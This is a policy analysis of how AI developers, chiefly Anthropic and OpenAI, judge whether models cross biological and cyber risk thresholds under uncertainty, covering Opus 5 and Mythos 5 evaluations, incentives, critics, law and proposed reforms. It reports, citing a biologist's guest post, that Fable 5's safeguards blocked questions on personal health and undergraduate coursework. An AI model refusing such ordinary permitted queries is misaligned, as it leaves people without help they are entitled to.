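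Anthropic released Opus 5 the next month and published more detail about it. In one test, developed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, the model studied RNA sequences with numerical scores, predicted the scores of other sequences and designed new ones to score highly. Dyno had given the same challenge to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. The model's average beat the group's 75th percentile on both prediction and design. In a second test, the model used only its own reasoning to predict which altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly, and it beat a specialised protein model.

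Anthropic treats high scores on these tests as early indicators that are necessary but not sufficient for CB-2, so Opus 5's scores do not show that it had reached the threshold. They also could not rule this out, because the model matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on many of the automated measures, and Anthropic had already found the judgement on Mythos 5 difficult.

Anthropic cleared Opus 5 largely by arguing that the model was less useful than Mythos 5 in practice. Part of the evidence came from a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein design project on its own. The aim was 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 failed both of its attempts, in one case producing 17 unranked designs after dropping part of the goal. Anthropic also noticed that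 Opus 5 tended to spend hours on elaborate checks that distracted it from the task.

Three runs are too few to support much of a conclusion. If the two models were equally good and only one of the three runs was going to succeed, that run would have been Mythos 5's a third of the time. A model that fails because it wastes time on checking may also do much better with a scientist who tells it to stop, and the well-resourced team that CB-2 concerns would have such scientists. Anthropic acknowledges that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers, so a poor result could be due to how its staff used the model.

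The argument for Opus 5 also depends on the earlier judgement about Mythos 5. If Anthropic were 80 per cent sure that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, and 80 per cent sure that Opus 5 was no stronger than Mythos 5, that would guarantee only 60 per cent confidence that Opus 5 was below CB-2. Other evidence could raise that figure, but the comparison alone cannot give much assurance about Opus 5 when Mythos 5 was in doubt.

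In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and released the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, with its existing biological safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic had acted as if Claude Opus 4 had crossed the lower threshold because it was unsure, but it did not take that step in 2026 when it was unsure about the upper threshold. Under its 2025 policy, the company would have had to show that Mythos 5 was unlikely to reach the upper threshold or else act as though it had. Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5, which it called much less clear, might well have failed that test.

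### The wrong incentives around a higher threshold

One of the two thresholds called for far more burdensome safeguards than the other. Anthropic never fully defined ASL-4, but Karnofsky writes that people generally took it to include protecting model weights from state-backed programmes. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

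He writes that this created "the wrong incentives" for risk assessment. Staff knew that declaring a model over the CBRN-4 threshold, or a similar one for automated AI research, could be extremely damaging to the company and would bring little visible public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that protections were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

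His testimony about the pressure is credible because it embarrasses his employer. His assurance that the pressure changed nothing deserves less weight, because he had advised on the policy and was judging his own work and his colleagues'. He also had a reason to stress the old policy's faults, because he had spent about a year arguing for its replacement.

The difficulty comes from attaching one fixed response to each threshold. Under the break-even rule, a safeguard's cost should affect whether a developer adopts it, but not how likely the developer thinks the danger is. Under the old policy, a company that could not afford the required response had no acceptable way to say so, and its easiest option was to conclude that the model was below the threshold. ASL-3 avoided this problem because Anthropic could afford it and had prepared it early.

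Karnofsky concludes that public commitments work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He considers robustness to biological misuse a partial success of that kind, but considers the protections expected for the upper thresholds nowhere near achievable. He also suggests that a pause by one company might not have helped. He expected developers to spend a long time in what he calls the "grey zone" and Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity". He thinks a company that stopped there would mostly look as if it were crying wolf, while its competitors carried on.

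Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. Instead, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved the protection of weights against state-level attackers to its recommendations for the industry. It also dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, replacing it with a list of public goals and with Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The reports cover all its public models and any internal ones that it thinks pose significant extra risk. Each report describes threats, abilities and protections together and estimates the overall risk, so Anthropic can report that risk has grown without first deciding that a model has crossed a threshold.

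GovAI agrees that the old arrangement created a perverse incentive, and it would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it will not keep. But its first reaction was rather negative, and some of its concerns remain. A pause would have been a costly and therefore credible sign of danger. A report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but defended releasing the model anyway would not cause the same alarm. Anthropic also still writes its own reports and decides what to redact. The policy requires outside review only under narrow conditions, such as when a model could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams and Anthropic has redacted the report significantly.

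The statements about Mythos 5 give both sides some support. Anthropic publicly admitted that its judgement on CB-2 was unclear, as Karnofsky had hoped companies would do once candour became less burdensome. But it became less burdensome because the admission no longer led to heavier safeguards. According to GovAI, Anthropic's unconditional commitment on chemical and biological weapons is to keep at least the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic does limit direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations, but this was not a response to the model crossing CB-2, because Anthropic had not found that it did.

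### Why cyber risk was quicker to settle

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra suggests that a developer can resolve its doubts quickly. OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and it confirmed that level 25 days later, on 1 September. Developers took longer in biology. OpenAI found that a model met the High threshold almost a year after its doubts about ChatGPT agent, an earlier model. Anthropic reached its positive judgement on Mythos 5.1 about fifteen months after its doubts about Claude Opus 4.

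The most likely explanation is that testers can observe much more of a cyberattack. An attacker does most of the work on a computer, so a model can attempt a whole attack and testers can see whether it breaks in. Anthropic ran five sets of cyber tests on Opus 5, and the UK AI Security Institute also tried the model on simulated networks. These tests could measure finding a software weakness separately from exploiting it. Opus 5 had improved at finding weaknesses but was well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. A simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one with people defending it, but that difference is much smaller than the difference between answering virology questions and working in a laboratory. Cyber tests also don't need novice participants, and testers can repeat them on a new model within days.

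Better measurement lets a developer adjust its safeguards more finely, although a quick answer does not necessarily lead to lighter ones, as Astra shows. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same cyber safeguards as Claude Fable 5, except that it now allows all users to search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers have more use for it. Anthropic made the exception to help people defend their own software, even though Opus 5 is better at finding vulnerabilities than Opus 4.8.

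## Whether the standard makes thresholds meaningless

If a developer applies a threshold's safeguards whenever it is unsure whether a model has crossed it, and it is unsure about every strong model, critics can fairly ask what purpose the threshold still serves.

### What critics object to

The most basic objection is that safeguards no longer show whether a model is dangerous. The June 2026 forum post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 above its lower biological threshold and below its upper one, but added safeguards in response to both findings. Outsiders therefore cannot infer from new safeguards what the developer concluded about a model.

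Readers also struggle to tell whether a model has reached a threshold or is only being treated as if it had. The same post states that Mythos 5 meets CB-1, although Anthropic reportedly wrote only that it would treat the model as if it did. In 2025, Lawfare, a website on law and national security, likewise called Claude Opus 4 the first model "to demonstrate a certain level of capability related to bioweapons", but then explained that Anthropic could not rule the capability out.

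Whether a company has kept its word can depend on whether a model has reached a threshold or is only being treated as if it had. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely accused Anthropic of dropping a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. One reader was unsure how Anthropic distinguishes a model that has reached ASL-3 from one it treats that way, and asked whether the company had technically kept its promise. Anthropic defended itself differently, telling Lovely that an October 2024 revision had replaced the promise and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered detailed warning tests, which the policy still lacked.

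His larger complaint was that a commitment means little if the company can withdraw it. Anthropic objected that it cannot change the policy at will, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose changes and the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. Nine months later the company replaced the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that outsiders had seen the safety levels as a way to bind Anthropic, and that its new commitments hold "unless they change their minds again". The old commitments were also looser than many readers thought, as GovAI notes, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections.

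Even with a fixed threshold, the developer decides how much doubt is enough. Jared Kaplan's explanation of Anthropic's approach, quoted by Perrigo, begins "If we feel like it's unclear". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a passage saying that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "retains discretion" over when to request deeper tests of models that may be nearing the Critical level. GovAI says that Anthropic will in effect be "grading its own homework". A company with this much freedom can find doubt only where its safeguards are ready. Anthropic acted on doubt at its lower threshold, for which it had prepared safeguards, but not at its upper one.

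Other critics doubt the company's motives. Entrepreneur reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture". The term normally means shaping regulation to benefit a company, though the magazine explained it as using safety warnings for marketing. The Washington Examiner's *Security expert* reports that critics accuse Anthropic of repeatedly crying wolf. Both articles are about Claude Mythos, mostly its cyber abilities.

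There is little evidence that companies give these warnings to gain publicity or to burden smaller competitors. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5, and the model went offline. The White House later dropped its restrictions, but a warning that leads to a government order against the product is a poor way to market it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) also proposes legal duties that would exempt companies with modest AI revenue and research spending, so the rules would not burden its smallest competitors. Even if a company does want publicity, it may still be right about its model.

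An anonymous biologist makes a stronger case in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* (2026), a guest post in a newsletter sponsored by Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI laboratories. The biologist fears that Anthropic's claims will bring harsh regulation of biology, and argues that anyone who calls a technology dangerous enough to need such rules must prove it. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's claims because they cannot see the tests, so the biologist examined BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark Anthropic had released, and reported several errors, including a question about a human organ that used data from mouse genes.

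This is only indirect evidence about the weapons tests. SecureBio and Deloitte helped to build several of those tests, and the biologist admits that some of the criticisms may be mistaken. But a company that asks governments to act on its results should expect them to ask for the data. The biologist also writes that Fable 5's safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. If so, the filters were no longer narrow, and a small chance of danger was a weaker reason for them than in 2025.

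### What a reader can infer from the safeguards

The objection that safeguards have stopped being informative has an exact form. Suppose that a developer's rule triggers safeguards for every dangerous model and for a share q of the safe ones. If 10 per cent of models are dangerous, then among those with safeguards the share that is dangerous is

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9q).

The table applies this to 1,000 hypothetical models, of which 100 are dangerous.

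| q | Models with safeguards | Chance that one of them is dangerous | Models cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 190 | 53% | 810 |
| 0.3 | 370 | 27% | 630 |
| 0.6 | 640 | 16% | 360 |
| 0.9 | 910 | 11% | 90 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 10% | 0 |

At q = 0.3, a reader who learns that a model has the safeguards should raise their estimate of the chance that it is dangerous from 10 to 27 per cent. At q = 0.9, the estimate should rise only to 11 per cent. Saturated tests increase q because safe models fail to clear them too. A rule based on comparison with an older model can raise q to 1. Samadi, in *Rewriting Threshold Classification under Uncertainty*, paraphrases Anthropic as applying ASL-3 safeguards to models whose general capability is comparable to or greater than that of Claude Opus 4. Under that rule every new flagship model gets the safeguards, so readers cannot infer from them whether the model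 gives dangerous help.

As q rises, clearances become rarer and can also become less reliable. In the table, a cleared model is certainly safe because the rule never misses a dangerous one. If the rule missed 5 of the 100 dangerous models, the chance that a cleared model was dangerous would be 5 in 635, or 0.8 per cent, at q = 0.3, and 5 in 95, or about 5 per cent, at q = 0.9.

In the earlier example, safeguards that cost $50 million are worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 10 per cent, so they are still worth having at 11 per cent as well as at 27. But the developer saves less by sorting its models as q rises. Compared with protecting all 1,000, the rule saves an average of $31.5 million per model at q = 0.3 and $4.5 million at q = 0.9. If the tests cost more per model than the rule saves, the developer would do better to skip them and protect every model.

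The calculation also covers only the fact that a model has safeguards. Readers can learn much more from a system card that gives scores and margins. Nobody knows q for any real developer, and the 10 per cent figure is also hypothetical. As models improve, q and the share of models that are dangerous may rise together. Safeguards would then be needed more often, even though their presence would be less informative.

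### What a threshold is for

Defenders can answer that a threshold is an instruction to take precautions and need not establish that a model is dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum defines thresholds for frontier AI as predefined notions of risk that indicate when a developer should do more. On that definition, a threshold works if it leads to sensible precautions. Shoppers similarly understand that a food company can recall a batch because it may be contaminated, without claiming that it is poisonous. The reply is a sound defense of the safeguards, but an instruction that applies to nearly every model is less a threshold than a general rule that new models need biological safeguards. That rule may be good, but a developer should then defend it as a general rule.

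The instruction did not apply to every model in 2025, since Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4. This shows that Anthropic treated Sonnet 4 differently from Claude Opus 4 in practice. It is weaker evidence that the standard itself distinguished them, because Sonnet 4 had also scored in the middle zone and Anthropic had already planned to protect only its most advanced model.

The best reply is that the safeguards existed long before anyone could have proved a need for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 after early warning alerts or because they could not rule out that further tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. When Claude Opus 4 came out, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that the company's protections met the required standard. If Anthropic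 had waited for a positive finding, it would have waited until September 2026. Nobody outside the company can say whether the safeguards stopped an attack in that time, but Anthropic could find and fix faults in them before it had a model it believed was dangerous.

The forum post on warning levels describes a bias that supports the cannot-rule-out standard. A developer can find that a model has crossed the upper threshold only with evidence that it could help with weapon development from beginning to end, which nobody can ethically test. The developer only has to name one missing or uncertain step to find that the model has not crossed it. The author concludes that thresholds of this kind favour a finding of "not crossed". Anthropic's 2025 rule did the opposite, because it counted a gap in the evidence against the model. The bias the post describes appears where a developer no longer follows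 that rule, so it is a reason to apply the rule more widely.

### The weak case for action by others

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, it hoped that reaching a threshold would matter to the whole industry. Anthropic would safeguard its own models and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too. In February 2026 it conceded that this plan to build consensus "did not play out in practice", though it saw some effect. It had found capability levels far more ambiguous than it expected, and its uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

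The break-even rule helps to explain why doubt can justify safeguards at one company but not at several. In the earlier example, a company acting alone, whose attackers had no alternative to its model, needed a chance of danger above 10 per cent. Two competing companies with equally capable models needed 20 per cent to justify acting together, because both had to pay for safeguards. A trigger with q at 0.9 leaves the chance at 11 per cent, which is enough for the company acting alone but not for the two together. At q = 0.3, the same announcement would have justified safeguards in both cases.

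The case was weak because the evidence was weak, but that doesn't mean Anthropic should have waited for proof. If it had waited, it would have had no case to make in 2025. The standard did some harm, though, because it gave the company less reason to pay for trials that might convince others.

Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation. In that climate, a clear finding on biology might have changed little in Washington. The company added that no company could provide the safeguards at the higher levels by itself, and cited the research organisation RAND, which says that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote this while explaining why it had replaced its policy, so it had a reason to stress obstacles outside its control, but the admission about its own evidence did not help its case.

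Some advocates did use the announcements. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued for rules that go beyond transparency, and cited multiple companies that had "stated their frontier models pose updated risks of enabling biological threats". That summary omits the companies' doubt. The warning may persuade more people in this form, but if a good trial later finds little uplift, advocates who repeat it will look as if they exaggerated.

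### What the law requires when results are uncertain

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must judge whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for what they do not know. The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after testing, tests that failed to draw out the model's best performance, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that people might get round.

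Suppose a developer sets a tier at an uplift of 2.8 and chooses a margin of 0.8. Any estimate above 2.0 then counts as reaching the tier, so Claude Opus 4, with an estimate of 2.53, would have needed stronger safeguards even if no one claimed its true uplift was above 2.8. The developer may release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and assess it again.

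Uncertainty thus counts against the model, much as it did under Anthropic's 2025 policy. But the Code specifies the size of the margin only as "appropriate". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers still choose how much risk is acceptable, but must do so before deciding whether to deploy and cannot adjust their tolerance to suit a launch. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* likewise describes this as replacing discretion at the time of release. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, but the only resulting instruction is that developers should extrapolate current trends when they identify risks.

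Signatories must explain their reasoning in reports to the EU's AI Office, including the safety margin, the uncertainties, and the foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would fail. The public sees only summaries, and only where necessary. When a signatory changes its framework, it must record how and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. That would make quiet changes like those Lovely complained about harder to hide from the regulator, but it would not prevent them.

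California took a lighter approach in its frontier AI law, SB 53, which AGORA's database of AI laws dates to 29 September 2025 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they must also comply with their frameworks and report, for each new model, whether it reached any of the thresholds and whether outsiders took part in the assessment. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation.

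A company that could not rule out that its model reached a threshold has no obvious way to answer whether the model "attained" it. The company could say no and explain that it added the safeguards anyway, or it could write its framework so that unresolved doubt counts as attainment. The law lets the company define attainment. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains, and lists expert-level help with biological weapons as an example. A developer that cannot exclude such help has arguably foreseen the risk, so its framework must address it. But these summaries of the law mention no required safety margin and no rule for how a developer should decide when its evidence is unclear.

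Anthropic's own proposal for legislation avoids the difficulty because it would apply to developers according to computing power, revenue and research spending, which a regulator can measure. It mentions a capability threshold only as something that may make sense later.

### How developers could repair the standard

The simplest fix is for developers to label dangers they have not ruled out differently from dangers they have demonstrated. Samadi suggests presenting ASL-3 as a precautionary decision based on imperfect evidence. Anthropic already used firmer wording for Mythos 5.1 than for Sonnet 5.5, but readers have to guess whether the difference is deliberate.

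Suppose that at q = 0.9 a developer also runs a rule-in test, and that it flags 40 of the 100 dangerous models and 18 of the 900 safe ones. A model labelled "shown" would have a 69 per cent chance of being dangerous, and one labelled "not excluded" about 7 per cent. If both groups shared a single label, the chance for any model with that label would be 11 per cent. The gain depends on a rule-in test that good, which in biology probably means a laboratory trial.

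Developers could also publish the margin a model must stay below before they see its results. The post on warning levels proposes intermediate triggers tied to data a company can collect, such as how long participants in an uplift trial take to finish or how much human correction the model needs. Because partial evidence would be enough to trigger a response, the company would have to justify not escalating. Google DeepMind's framework similarly sets specific alert thresholds for its early warning tests.

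Anthropic once had such lines and gave them up, partly because its tests changed too quickly. Nearly every model would still fall within a margin set on a saturated test, but publication would at least let outsiders see that this had happened. Publication need not reveal anything useful to an attacker, though how much a company should disclose depends on its audience. Ho and Berg ask whether biological evaluations are meant to inform the public, change how laboratories behave or prompt policymakers to act, since each purpose calls for different information.

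A probability would tell readers more than any label, and governments might well respond differently to a 4 per cent chance than to a 40 per cent chance. The EU Code accepts numerical estimates but also words such as "moderate". A range would be more honest than a single figure, which could look more precise than it is. Developers could also forecast something that a trial will measure, such as the success rate of novices using the new model, so that others could check over time how good their estimates are.

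Provisional measures tend to become permanent, which an expiry date would address. If the safeguards lapsed after a year, a company could remove them by doing no further research. It would be safer for the claim of uncertainty to expire instead, so that the developer had to publish what it had done to resolve the question and why doubt remained. The EU Code comes close to this by requiring an updated report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions, such as when the model's abilities have not changed or a stronger one will replace it within a month. But it does not require the developer to fund a new trial.

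Letting an outside body make the determination would most directly answer critics who object that developers judge themselves. Ho and Berg suggest that people might trust tests by the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart, SecureBio or RAND more, but note that such bodies often cannot test the newest models before release. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations for broad outside review. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help create such organisations by promising to work with them. California's legislators removed a proposed requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to meet opponents' concerns, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly. The EU Code expects developers to involve outside evaluators or justify their absence, but still leaves the determination to the developer.

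An outside body would have less reason to reach the conclusion that suited a company's launch. It could also apply one standard to every company, so that OpenAI's o3 and gpt-5-thinking, for example, would not have been treated differently despite similar results. But it would have to rely on the same saturated tests and the same small number of laboratory trials. Unless someone also paid for better evidence, it would often have to report that it could not rule out the danger either.
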